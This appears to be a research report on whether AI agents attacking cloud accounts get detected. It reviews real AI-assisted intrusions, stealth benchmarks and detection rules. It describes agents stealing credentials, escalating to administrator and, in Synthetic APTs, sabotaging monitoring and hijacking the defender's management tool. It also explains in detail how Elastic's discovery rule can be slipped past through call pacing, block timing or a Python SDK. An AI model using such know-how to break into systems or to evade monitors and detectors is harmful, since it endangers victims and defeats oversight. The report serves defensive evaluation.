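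The statement draws on incidents that organisations had reported, so it is broader than any single test. But relying on reports creates a selection effect, because organisations can report only the intrusions they notice. If some agents were quiet enough to go unnoticed, they would be missing from the evidence, and agents would seem noisier than they are.

A week later, the NCSC responded to the news that two OpenAI models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thinks the latest models could possibly, perhaps even probably, compromise some UK company networks. The NCSC added that such attacks would likely be detectable, though detection helps only if defenders respond in time.

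Zero Energy can't support the NCSC's claim about detection. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the range had automated endpoint protection but no security team and no human or AI incident response. It was entirely on-premises, with no cloud identity provider and no real users. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection in a live network. The NCSC's claim is therefore an expert judgement about company networks in general, not a measurement of detection in the cloud.

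The range does show how much time a defender might have. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to solve it, and 5 hours 18 minutes in its fastest run. A team that takes half an hour to respond could lose most of those hours to delays and still stop the agent, if something raised an alert early on. The same team would usually fail against Tracebit's agents, which became administrators in 14 minutes on average. The targets and goals differ too much for a strict comparison, but a well-secured system can make an alert more useful by slowing the agent down.

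### How the results fit together

| Test | Account | Detector | What it flagged | What the published result does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Staging copy of its AWS research platform | One basic commercial system and one more advanced system | Basic: nothing. Advanced: some aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic | Product names, alert counts, timing, results by model |
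| Unit 42 | Isolated Google Cloud environment with planted flaws | Its own company's Cortex products | Eight types of alert, from enumeration to theft | Alert counts, timing, false alarms, Google's own detection |
| Tracebit | Live AWS environment with decoys | Its own canaries | An early warning in 95.9% of compromising runs | Detectors that look for unusual calls, and runs that failed |
| Government Cyber Coordination Centre | None, only public code | None | Nothing to flag | Detection of any kind |

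The results from AISI and Unit 42 are compatible, although AISI's basic alerting system flagged nothing and Unit 42 lists eight kinds of alert. AISI's more advanced system also flagged its agent, and Cortex is closer to that system than to the basic one because it looks for unusual behaviour as well as fixed patterns. Unit 42 didn't test a basic alerting system, so its results don't contradict AISI's finding that one can miss an agent entirely. Both sets of results also fit the NCSC's guidance, which ties detection to effective monitoring.

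A list of alert types also doesn't show how much of an agent's activity was detected. A type is listed even if it fired only once, so Cortex could have raised eight types of alert for Zealot's behaviour and still missed most of its calls. AISI likewise says only that its advanced system identified "some" of the aggressive behaviour, so most of what the agents did in that test could also have gone unflagged.

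The attacks also differed. Unit 42 planted well-known weaknesses, and security companies already have rules for well-known steps such as stealing a token from the metadata service. AISI's agent found a flaw specific to AISI's platform, so no vendor could have written a rule for those exact five steps. But a vendor can write a rule for an agent's trial and error while it looks for such a flaw. The repeated attempts to assume credentials may well have been this kind of trial and error.

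If so, AISI's advanced system may have detected the search for a way in rather than the attack itself. An agent that made fewer wrong guesses would then be harder to catch, even if it never tried to hide. Deliberate evasion could make detection harder still, but AISI and Unit 42 didn't include staying unnoticed in their agents' goals.

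## What did the logs record when AI-run intrusions hit real cloud accounts?

Investigators have published records of several cloud intrusions that they attribute at least partly to AI. The logs show bursts of calls to list resources, refused requests, account numbers that did not belong to the victim, and names such as "pentest" that intruders gave their own work. Most of these traces could also come from a script or a careless human. Few of the reports describe an alert that stopped the intruder.

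### An administrator's key in eight minutes

The most detailed record comes from the cloud security company Sysdig. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an AWS account on 28 November 2025. The intruder found a working access key in public storage buckets that held data for AI models. The key belonged to a non-administrator user who could read much of the account and change its Lambda functions.

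The intruder listed resources in at least ten AWS services and tried and failed to assume several roles with administrative-sounding names. To create a key for a more powerful user, they then misused an existing function that ran with administrator rights. The first user they chose, "adminGH", was not an administrator, so they rewrote the function until they had an administrator's key. They went from the first stolen key to the administrator's key in eight minutes.

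Sysdig counts 19 principals in the attack: five users and 14 sessions in which the intruder had assumed a role. Those sessions used only six roles, so the total is 11 if each role counts once. A detector that groups calls by session would have had 19 short streams of activity to analyze, while one that groups them by user and role would have had 11 longer ones.

The intruder changed their source address with every request to avoid detection. This defeats detectors that link calls by address. But they also named their sessions "explore", "escalation" and "pwned". CloudTrail stores those names in plain text, so an analyst reading the log could have found them suspicious without a baseline of normal activity.

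In the refused requests, the intruder tried to assume a default administrator role in one account after another, including three outside the victim's organisation. Two of those three had the account numbers 123456789012 and 210987654321. The third may belong to a stranger, whose own log would have no entry for the refused attempt.

Brucato and Clark consider the account numbers typical of AI hallucination. They also cite how quickly the intruder produced code with comments and thorough error handling, and a script that downloads from a nonexistent GitHub repository. The account numbers are weak evidence on their own, because AWS uses 123456789012 as a placeholder in its documentation and a person could have copied it from an example. The script is better evidence, because a person has little reason to link to a repository that doesn't exist. One session was called "claude-session", but callers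 can choose any session name.

Together, these clues make it likely that a language model wrote some of the code and perhaps chose some of the calls. They don't show how much a person decided, and Sysdig's title calls the intrusion "AI-assisted", not autonomous.

### A burst, a decoy and an extortion attempt

In November 2026, Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, published the CloudTrail record of an intrusion that covered eight identities, four AWS accounts and 16 days. Elastic Security Labs' report, *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds*, is named for a burst of calls that came about 2.5 milliseconds apart on average, far too fast for a model to read one reply before choosing the next call. Software must have sent them as a batch, which an ordinary script could also have done.

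The evidence for AI therefore has to come from something other than the burst. Elastic calls the intrusion AI-run and ties it to CyberStrikeAI, an AI penetration-testing platform, but identifying the tool doesn't show how much the AI did. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) covers Microsoft's investigation of another intrusion, on an internet provider's Linux servers, that Microsoft linked to an attacker's copy of CyberStrikeAI. Microsoft concluded that AI had assisted parts of the work but did not call the operation fully autonomous.

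AWS caught an AI agent breaking into a decoy server, according to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026). The server was one of tens of thousands of decoy sensors in AWS's MadPot network, and AWS had set it up to offer tools to AI models. The agent asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, picked the one that returned cloud credentials. Within ten seconds it had tested the credentials, which were fake. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including listing storage buckets and users, setting up lasting access and trying five ways to get data out.

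That is about one action every eight seconds, which leaves a model time to choose each step. AWS argued that a person would have needed far longer to understand unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script would not normally be able to use them. AWS had only "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous agent, because a carefully written script could have been as fast. That caution seems right, since a script could find a credentials tool by searching the tool descriptions for the word "credentials", although switching between five methods of theft would take more planning.

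The visitor made no syntax errors in its 94 actions, whereas Sysdig's intruder needed several attempts to find the right user. If both were using AI, then not all AI intruders work by trial and error, and a detector that depends on failed calls might catch Sysdig's intruder but miss the visitor.

The fourth case, from the Israeli security company Sygnia, lasted 72 hours. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, reports that a lone intruder got an AWS access key through weaknesses in an internet-facing application. The intruder then used AI to simultaneously look for more credentials, set up ways back in, copy databases, and disrupt services to pressure the victim. Sygnia estimates that the work would have taken weeks without AI.

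Sygnia's conclusion that AI was involved appears to rely heavily on the speed and volume of activity after the break-in. Work on four tasks at once is weaker evidence of AI than it seems, because several people, or one person with good scripts, could do the same.

### Evidence from the attackers' own files

Investigators can be more confident when they find the attacker's own records. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an attack on the AI company Perplexity in late October and early November 2026. Investigators found an exposed server with more than 10,000 of the attacker's files, including probing scripts and the working folders of an open-source agent tool called CAIRN. The files showed, as cloud logs could not have, that the agent ran almost entirely on its own and was looking for AWS credentials that would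 give it access to two frontier models.

The agent never got into Perplexity's internal systems, so the traces come mostly from Perplexity's own service. In 13 minutes, it sent about 48,000 requests to 28,000 guessed addresses in Perplexity's API. It also tried 3,681 lookups in S3 for files that often hold passwords. If those lookups went straight to Perplexity's buckets, a CloudTrail trail with default settings would have recorded none of them.

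The operator spread the probing across more than 40 throwaway accounts and about 290 proxy addresses so that no single account would show its full extent. As in the Sysdig case, the operator tried to evade detection, while also generating an enormous amount of noise.

Wiz, another cloud security company, found the same combination in a dozen campaigns. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) describe intruders who use ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, and similar tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) also reports highly automated intrusions with such frameworks. In one campaign, which Wiz calls ARTEX-Harvester, almost every request came from a different address, and the intruders used more than 220 addresses against a single target. Yet they put "pentest" in the names of their client software and workspaces, along with a task number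 that rose during the campaign.

In one of the cases Wiz describes, investigators had both the operator's leaked logs and the victim's logs, so they could compare what the attacker's software did with what the defender could see. In other cases, labels are the main evidence linking the activity to a framework. McCarthy and Ramati warn that ARTEX has hundreds of forks and that activity under its name comes from many unrelated operators, so finding the same label in two accounts doesn't mean that the same intruder, or even the same version of the tool, was in both.

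### One quiet call, then 800,000

Intruders can also keep their activity low for days. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, traced two cloud keys stolen from a company serving AI developers. Within half an hour of the theft, somebody tested each key with one request to an AI model. Over the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 unauthorised calls a day.

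Four days after the first test of one key, the intruder used it to try models from many companies and check the account's usage limits. Bulk use started 22 seconds later. A second machine made more than a thousand calls in under a minute, and over the next 30 hours the intruder made about 800,000 calls to AI models before the defenders dealt with the key.

The quiet phase may not have involved an agent. The two keys were used in step, about a minute apart, which Read and McCarthy interpret as a single job checking that the keys still worked. A simple scheduled script could do this. Several companies that lost data in the same wave of attacks reported a "swarm" of agents, so AI may have stolen the keys and ordinary software may then have used them.

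Detecting the first call would have given the best chance to stop the misuse, but that call would also have been the hardest to recognise. The keys were already being used for many legitimate calls, so the new call stood out mainly because it came from a home internet address. An intrusion test that stops once the agent has a working key does not cover any of this misuse.

### Traces that recur

Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that autonomous agents used standard tools but left "distinct operational traces". The traces in these cases are distinctive mainly in combination, since nearly all of them have ordinary explanations individually.

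The logs most often recorded bursts of listing calls. Elastic's detection rule for these bursts triggers when one identity makes more than five different discovery calls within ten seconds through AWS's command-line tool, according to CraftedSignal's *AWS CLI Discovery from Single Resource* (2026). Elastic rates the alert "low", and its *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* warns that administrators and automated systems may legitimately produce the same pattern. The rule would also treat an agent that made six different calls in ten seconds much like one that made 56 in a fraction of a second.

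Human intruders explore accounts in this way too. Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* lists such calls among routine attacker tactics, along with an attempt to create a security group with the misspelt name "Administratorsz". In October 2026, an intruder exploited several companies' trust in an AWS account associated with the data company Qubole. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how the intruder listed resources, collected secrets and tested the credentials they found. These steps closely resemble those in the Sysdig case, and none of them requires an AI.

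This overlap is to be expected if AI mostly speeds up what intruders already did, as Wiz's *Cloud Threats Retrospective 2026* concluded about the 2025 incidents it analysed.

Haag's Splunk rule counts refused requests, which suggest that an intruder is exploring and don't mean the intrusion failed. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) describes intruders who reached production secrets even though AWS had blocked some of their calls. The refusals are not evidence that these attacks were AI-run.

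Some requests fail for reasons unrelated to permissions. Sysdig's intruder tried five times to rent a very large machine with graphics processors, but AWS had none available. They then rented a smaller one for $32.77 an hour. An emulator can't run out of machines, so an agent in a mock cloud might well succeed on the first attempt and leave one log entry instead of six.

Invented identifiers are the clearest sign of a language model, but of these cases, only Sysdig's has good examples. The guessed addresses in the Perplexity attack are different because trying thousands of likely names is an old technique that doesn't require AI.

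Checks on logging are also rarer than the other traces. The intruder in Sysdig's case checked whether the account logged requests to its AI models and their replies, found that it didn't, and then called nine models. CloudTrail recorded the calls but not what the intruder asked. Sysdig had seen the same check in earlier thefts of AI access, so it may be more a common step in such thefts than a sign of an AI-run intrusion.

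| Trace | Who else might leave it | Would an emulator show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of listing calls | Administrators and inventory scripts | Noctaxris logs calls as they happen, but Floci has no entries for most listing calls |
| Refused requests | Badly configured software | Only if the emulator checks permissions and logs the refusal |
| Account numbers from outside the organisation | Somebody who copied sample code | Only if the emulator rejects accounts it doesn't know |
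| Labels such as "pentest" | Authorised penetration testers | Only if its log keeps the names of sessions and client software |
| A new source address for each request | Any criminal who rents proxies | Not in a sealed test, where all calls come from the same machine or private network |
| Check on whether logging is on | Auditors and earlier intruders | Only if the emulator supports the call and logs reads |

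An emulator that doesn't check account numbers could lose the trace of the agent's most conspicuous mistake and also make that mistake look like a success. If the emulator accepted 123456789012 and returned credentials, a tester would credit the agent with reaching an account that doesn't exist.

The agent's command history could fill some of these gaps, because testers can record every command. But it may contain far fewer entries than a cloud log. If an agent runs one script that makes 56 API calls, its history may show a single command, while CloudTrail would have 56 entries.

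### What anybody noticed at the time

Brucato and Clark list eleven Sysdig rules relevant to the attack, including rules for changes to functions, new access keys and mass listing of users. The list shows that the log held enough information for an alert, but it doesn't show that a defender received one. Brucato and Clark don't report that any of the rules fired during the attack. Somebody eventually revoked the intruder's access, but the report doesn't explain what prompted this or how long it took.

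Elastic likewise presents two detections "built to catch" the CyberStrikeAI intrusion. Rules designed around a known intrusion should recognise it, so they are better evidence of the chances of catching a similar one than of what the victim knew. The intrusion lasted 16 days, which suggests that no early alert led to an effective response, although the intruder may have been active on only a few of those days.

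In Sygnia's case, the victim had gaps in its monitoring and incident preparation. The intruder also had a reason to be noticed, since extortion works only if the victim knows about it. Blocked storage and stopped services would have revealed the attack even without a detection service.

Any visit to the AWS decoy was suspicious in itself, as with Tracebit's canaries. The recording shows the visitor's behaviour well, but it does not test whether GuardDuty would have flagged the same actions in a customer's account.

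Wiz gives the clearest evidence of detection, although, like Sysdig and Elastic, it sells the products it describes. Those products flagged the ARTEX-Harvester activity with rules that don't depend on which framework an intruder uses, and Wiz's sensor caught suspicious behaviour inside a container cluster. McCarthy and Ramati call the attacks "far from stealthy", but they don't say when the alerts fired, and the intruder still copied secrets and gained full control of a cluster at one organisation.

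Perplexity's agent platform first flagged the attack on 2 November, five to nine days after the attacker created the first accounts. No single account showed the whole pattern, so a detector had to combine activity from many of them. The delay did little damage because Perplexity's other defences had kept the agent out. An attacker who had got in could have used those days to steal data.

In the Qubole case, the first published warning came from an outside security company, Sentra, which noticed suspicious activity in several customers' accounts and recognised it as one attack. A single customer would have seen only unusual activity from a trusted partner's role, which is harder to interpret.

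### Why these cases cannot give a detection rate

A detection rate is the number of intrusions defenders noticed divided by the number that took place. Published cases help only with the first number, because they have the same selection effect as the incident reports behind the NCSC's view.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 100 AI-run intrusions, 60 are noisy and 40 are quiet. Victims notice 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, or 54 and 4. Investigators can study only those 58 cases, of which 93% are noisy, compared with 60% of all the intrusions. Someone who read only the case reports would think nearly all AI intruders are reckless.

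The way investigators identify AI use skews the sample further. They often infer it from extreme speed, invented account numbers or careless labels. An agent that worked slowly, made no mistakes and gave its sessions ordinary names would probably be recorded as a human, if it was recorded at all. If researchers then conclude from the AI cases that agents are fast and careless, their finding partly reflects how the cases were selected.

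The intruder's goal also affects which intrusions get reported. A thief who runs 800,000 model calls on someone else's account leaves a large bill, and an extortionist sends a demand, but a spy can copy one database without doing either. Theft of AI access and extortion feature heavily in these reports, perhaps partly because their victims eventually find out even without a detector.

Decoys avoid one of these biases because they record every visitor, including those a company would not have noticed. But they attract intruders who search the internet widely for easy targets, so an agent aimed at one company might never come across MadPot.

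The attackers' files are a more promising source. The server in the Perplexity case also held working folders for two other companies, and the attacker had obtained cloud credentials at both. If investigators recovered a complete list of one operator's targets, they could ask each victim whether it had noticed the intrusion before investigators contacted it. The answers would give a detection rate, but only for that operator, tool and group of victims.

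The rising task numbers in the ARTEX-Harvester campaign might offer a rougher estimate. Wiz used them to link activity at different victims, but gaps in the sequence could also indicate how many tasks nobody has found. A single intrusion could account for hundreds of the missing numbers, though, so they can't be treated as a count of victims.

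## How well can stealth be scored without a real cloud account?

Researchers without a real cloud account can get some evidence about an agent's stealth. They can ask AI models to judge the agent's transcript, give it separate evasion tasks, put it in a range with working defences, or run published detection rules over its recorded API calls. None of the published results below compares scores from these methods with the alerts that AWS, Microsoft or Google would raise for the same calls in a cloud account.

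### AI judges

A transcript contains every command an agent ran and every reply it received. In StealthBench, three AI models read each transcript and a written standard for the task, then decide by majority vote whether the agent was careless. Dawson and Wood based the benchmark on 11 incidents from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. In one incident, an agent found a working API key and copied it into a file upload, which left the key in the target company's server logs.

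The benchmark covers six kinds of failure: leaked credentials, destructive changes, requests that set off defences, identifying marks in traffic, private notes in finished reports, and unnecessary activity. A cloud detection service might flag destructive changes or a burst of unnecessary calls, but it would not detect private notes in a report. The overall score therefore measures more than the chance of an alert.

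Every scenario has a quiet solution and a reckless one. The instructions don't mention stealth, so the scores reflect how agents behave when not asked to be careful. The agents solved the task in 68.4% of 771 usable runs, but both solved it and passed the stealth check in only 43.8%. The judges therefore failed about 36% of the successful runs on stealth.

That 36% is not an estimate of the share of successful runs that would produce a timely alert. In one scenario, the agent had to show that an ordinary account could change a company's user list. Trinity Large Thinking added one harmless test user, and the judges passed the run. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the roles of all five existing users and then deleted them. The judges were right to treat these runs differently, but in an AWS account, adding even one test user would be logged, and GuardDuty might flag it.

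The gap between solving a task and solving it quietly also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In one scenario, every model solved the task quietly in every run. Another scenario required the agent to receive a message from the target at an outside address. Agents succeeded in 70.4% of those runs but never quietly, because they all used addresses that were persistent or easy to trace. A benchmark with more scenarios like the second would have shown a much wider gap.

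Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest rate of quiet solutions, 53.8%, against 40.0% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Much of that lead comes from the mix of tasks, which differed between models because of provider errors and repeat runs. Opus 4.8 had ten runs of the scenario that every model always solved quietly and only five of one that no model ever solved quietly, while Nemotron had five of each. If every scenario counts equally, Opus 4.8's score falls to 45% and its lead shrinks from about 14 percentage points to five. Dawson and Wood argue that unequal numbers of runs don't bias such comparisons because each score is a rate, but each rate still depends on how often the model ran each scenario.

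The test software may have made some agents noisier too. It stopped any command after 30 seconds, while some of the rate limits in the scenarios required a 60-second wait. Dawson and Wood acknowledge that this made waiting awkward and may have encouraged agents to look for a way around the limit.

The three judges gave the same verdict on 87.9% of transcripts. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.834. Dawson and Wood point out that this shows consistency, not accuracy. All three judges were among the eight models tested, so they could share blind spots with the agents they judged. The judges could also read the thoughts that agents wrote down before acting, which no defender would see. Dawson and Wood leave for future work a comparison with human experts and one with endpoint detection products, which monitor individual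 machines.

*PentestJudge* had already compared AI judges with human experts in 2025. It evaluates an agent's work through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent avoided creating unnecessary processes. AI judges and experienced penetration testers answered these questions for three attacks on a practice network of five Windows machines. The attacks averaged 138 tool calls.

The paper scores each judge by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that were right with the share of actual positives it found. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that answered at random scored 0.49. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best overall with 0.83, but it scored only 0.50 on operational security, the group of requirements closest to stealth. GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 on that group and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.07. A judge can therefore recognise success well and still be poor at recognising noise. GPT-4.1's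 lead is uncertain, because GPT-4.1 had carried out the attacks and there were only three.

Some AI judges misread the requirements. One requirement told the agent not to repeat scans, because repetition creates noise, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed an agent on this requirement for scanning too little. More specific wording fixed mistakes like this, and newer models may make fewer of them. The human experts read the same transcripts as the AI judges, so even a perfect F1 score would show only that a judge agrees with experts about what looks noisy, and a detector might react differently.

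### Separate evasion tasks

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of new models, has a set of short tasks in three areas: attacks on networks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evasion. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* defines evasion as the ability to avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools.

The scores come from three Irregular reports: *Model Evaluation* for GPT-5.3-Codex; *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which also covers GPT-5.5; and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which gives new figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

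| Model | Evasion | Network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 53% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own report | 56% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the GPT-6 Astra report | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 100% |

Evasion scores have barely changed, while other abilities have improved a lot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at Irregular's long, multi-stage attacks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did no better at evasion. The small differences in the evasion column mean little because GPT-5.6 Sol's score differs by five points between the two reports.

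A model can average about half on the evasion tasks by solving each one some of the time or by never solving some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once, so it could do every evasion task, but not reliably. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. The two it never solved must have been evasion tasks, because it averaged 100% in the other two areas.

Reliability matters more for evasion than for most skills, because an intruder who fails once may already have raised an alert. If an intruder had to evade detection three times, with an independent 56% chance of success each time, all three attempts would succeed about 18% of the time. A tester who counted a task as solved after one success in several attempts would overlook the failures.

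Irregular doesn't publish the evasion tasks, say how many of the 22 tasks test evasion, or name the security tools involved, so readers can't tell whether any involve cloud logs or how a skilled person would score. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* calls tests of single skills very useful but not enough to capture real attacks, which chain many tasks together. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* warns that the model's abilities carry over less well to operations where avoiding detection is critical.

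An evasion task measures how well a model can stay hidden when that is its goal, not how much noise it makes while pursuing another goal. GPT-5.6 Sol passed about half of Irregular's evasion attempts, yet in StealthBench, where nobody told it to be discreet, it deleted an entire user list. The comparison is imperfect because Dawson and Wood had to run GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning switched off. Still, the evasion score alone would have given a developer little reason to expect that behaviour.

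### Ranges with working defences

A range with real detection software replaces a judge's opinion with actual alerts. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) built one from eight machines in Azure and protected it with Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that monitors activity on individual machines. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration tester made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. They don't give NodeZero a stealth score because they wanted to compare AI agents that configure defences, but their data show that one would be hard to calculate.

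One Defender rule blocks programs from stealing credentials from Windows' memory. It fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts to extract credentials. Prinos and Brush found that mostly ordinary Windows and Azure processes had set it off, so the true detection rate was probably much lower than the 15% these counts suggest. A second rule, for commands sent from another machine, fired 47 times against 66 actions by NodeZero. That count may be too low because Defender reports each process at most once an hour.

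Matching alerts to actions by time was no easier. Neither rule logged a block within a minute of a matching action, and the typical delay was between 8 and 24 minutes. Defender produced about 207,000 alerts across the experiment, roughly 87 for each of the 2,400 or so recorded attacker actions. In the starting runs, before the AI agents changed any of Defender's settings, Prinos and Brush's matching process classed 96% to 100% of events as detected. With so many alerts, some would fall close to almost any action by chance.

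Defender's behaviour also changed during the experiment. Its automatic response blocked 111 actions in a starting run on 18 May and 991 in another two days later, although nobody had changed the configuration. This was partly because alerts left over from earlier attacks raised the machines' risk scores, which made Defender intervene sooner in later attacks. If researchers had tested one agent on each date, the second could have looked nine times as noisy even if both had behaved the same way.

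*Synthetic APTs* measures stealth as the time until an AI defender first notices the attacker. In 20 runs, attackers based on Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five known state-linked hacking groups. The study used the same two simulated networks as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

When defenders noticed the attack, they took between 8 minutes and just over two hours. The paper's text mentions three runs in which they never noticed, but its table lists four. Another three runs have no detection time, for example because the defender's session ended early. In the technology company's network, the attackers succeeded in all ten runs and went unnoticed in three, an undetected success rate of 30%. The study counts even a log entry as detection, so a stricter definition could only raise that rate.

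In the fourth unnoticed run, the attacker made more than 80,000 attempts to guess passwords, without success. This was not stealthy, but the defender, a smaller model, missed it. The same model also missed an attacker imitating the same group in the company network, whereas a defender based on Opus 4.6 noticed one after 21 minutes. Each combination was run only once, but time to detection clearly depends on the defender as well as the attacker.

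*Synthetic APTs* reports that no attacker used traditional evasion, such as encrypting its control traffic or removing traces, even when imitating a group known for stealth. But the paper's list of observed techniques includes sabotaged monitoring settings and encoded commands, which look like attempts to avoid an alert. In eight of the ten runs in the company network, the attackers also took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing machines, and sent commands through it. The monitoring software could not easily distinguish these commands from routine administration.

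The detection times are unlikely to carry over to a cloud account. Most alerts came from network scans and repeated failed logins, and an agent with a stolen AWS key needs neither. The study also excluded cloud techniques from its comparison with the real groups.

### Published rules over recorded calls

Detection rules need only a log, so researchers can run them on any test that records its calls. Anyone who runs the same rule on the same log will get the same result. That result can depend heavily on a few settings, as it does with Elastic's rule for bursts of discovery calls, mentioned earlier.

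The rule selects calls made with AWS's command-line tool to any of 12 services, if the operation's name begins with Describe, Get, List or Generate. It groups these calls into fixed ten-second blocks, such as 14:00:00 to 14:00:09, and counts the distinct operations each identity called in each block. A count above five raises an alert.

Suppose an agent uses build-bot's stolen key to make seven calls in nine seconds.

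| Time | Call | Different operations so far in this block |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:04 | GetCallerIdentity | 1 |
| 14:00:05 | ListUsers | 2 |
| 14:00:06 | ListRoles | 3 |
| 14:00:08 | ListBuckets | 4 |
| 14:00:11 | DescribeInstances | 1 (new block) |
| 14:00:12 | DescribeDBInstances | 2 |
| 14:00:13 | ListKeys | 3 |

The seven calls fall into two blocks, four in one and three in the other, so there is no alert. If the agent had started four seconds earlier, all seven would have fallen into one block and raised an alert. With a random starting time, this sequence would trigger the rule 30% of the time. Other small changes to the rule or the agent also affect the result.

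| Change | Highest count | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | No |
| Agent starts four seconds earlier | 7 | Yes |
| Rule needs more than three operations instead of more than five | 4 | Yes |
| Rule uses one-minute blocks | 7 | Yes |
| Rule checks every possible ten-second period | 7 | Yes |
| Agent makes its calls two seconds apart | 4 | No |
| Agent makes the same calls from a Python program | 0 | No |

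An agent that leaves at least two seconds between calls cannot trigger the rule, because no block can hold more than five calls. The visitor to AWS's decoy server averaged one action every eight seconds, and at a steady pace it would have had at most two actions in any block. The rule therefore mainly catches scripts, including those that agents write, and tends to miss models that read each reply before choosing the next call. The same script could also get different results on an emulator and in AWS, because more calls fit into each block if the emulator replies faster.

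Another gap is that the rule groups calls by the full name of the identity. For a role, that name includes the session name, so the rule would have counted each of the 14 role sessions in Sysdig's case separately.

The agent could steal the payroll file in two seconds without triggering this rule. Of build-bot's ten calls in the earlier example, only ListAccessKeys, DescribeInstances and GetRolePolicy would always count. GetSecretValue belongs to a service that isn't on the list, and GetObject would count only if the company paid to log file-level events. The total could therefore never exceed four, which is too few to trigger the rule. A useful test would need many rules, covering changes to permissions and logging as well as discovery.

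A replay may also favour the defender more than live monitoring does. In live use, the rule runs every five minutes and searches the last six minutes of records. CloudTrail typically takes up to five minutes to deliver an event, so the search might miss a late record, depending on how the customer's system handles late arrivals. A researcher who replays a finished log has every record from the start.

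An emulator's log can make an agent look quieter or more conspicuous than it would in a company's account. Floci doesn't record most listing calls, so the rule would find almost nothing in its log. An emulator that records everything can make the agent stand out too much, because the log contains no ordinary activity. In a company where inventory software triggers the rule every night, analysts may have learned to ignore the alert.

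### Noise, evasion and real alerts

The substitutes differ mainly in whether they measure noise or evasion, and in what kind of detection, if any, lies behind the score.

| Substitute | Noise | Evasion | Detection behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthBench | Yes, mixed with other kinds of carelessness | Hardly, because the instructions don't mention hiding | None, only AI judges |
| *PentestJudge* | Yes, if the requirements cover it | Attempts, but not whether they worked | None, though human experts checked the judges |
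| Irregular's tasks | No | Yes | Security tools that Irregular doesn't name |
| Prinos and Brush's range | Possibly, after careful matching of alerts to actions | Not tested | A commercial Microsoft product for individual machines |
| *Synthetic APTs* | Partly, through time to detection | Only as observed behaviour | Open-source monitoring and an AI defender |
| Elastic's rule | One kind, bursts of discovery calls | Only if testers compare runs with and without instructions to hide | A rule that Elastic offers its customers |

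Prinos and Brush come closest to checking a score against a cloud provider's alerts, since Microsoft makes Defender, the product they tested against. In NodeZero's records, 15 actions appeared to have failed because Defender intervened, and Microsoft's data contained a matching block for 13 of them. But 15 events on Windows machines are weak evidence of how Defender for Cloud would treat a series of API calls.

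Without such a check, researchers can't tell whether a substitute overstates or understates how detectable an agent is. Three judges might rate a long series of listing calls as noisy when GuardDuty would raise no alert, because the key's owner makes the same calls every morning. They might also pass a single, well-chosen call that GuardDuty flags because it comes from an address on a threat list.

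Organisations that have already tested agents in real accounts could fill much of this gap cheaply. Dawson and Wood paid about $62 for three judges to score 770 transcripts, and running a published rule over a saved log costs very little. If AISI, Unit 42 or Tracebit kept their agents' transcripts and logs, they could score the same runs with judges and published rules, then report how often each agreed with the alerts their detectors raised.

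## What does a real-account test need before its alerts can be trusted?

Alerts from a real account are good evidence about an agent only if the tester knows whether the detectors were working, what they flag when nobody is attacking, and which alerts the test equipment would have raised anyway. Finding this out can take far longer than the attack. Tracebit's agents took 14 minutes on average to become administrators, while a baseline may take a month of ordinary activity to establish.

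### New accounts are poorly defended

Researchers have good reason to test in a new account, because it keeps the agent away from anything valuable. But GuardDuty is initially off in a new account and has no history to work from, and AWS says the wait for a first finding depends on how active the account is.

An agent can go unflagged for reasons unrelated to stealth. Google's finding for access from an unusual location isn't available to customers who activate Security Command Center for a single project, as a cautious researcher might, according to Google Cloud's *Persistence: New Geography*. Microsoft's alert for unfamiliar sign-ins stays off while Entra learns a new user's habits. Microsoft says a user can return to this learning mode after a long period of inactivity, so a test user created in spring and left idle until autumn may be no better protected than a new one. Microsoft's alert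 for password spraying, in which an attacker tries common passwords on many users, fires only if one of the passwords works.

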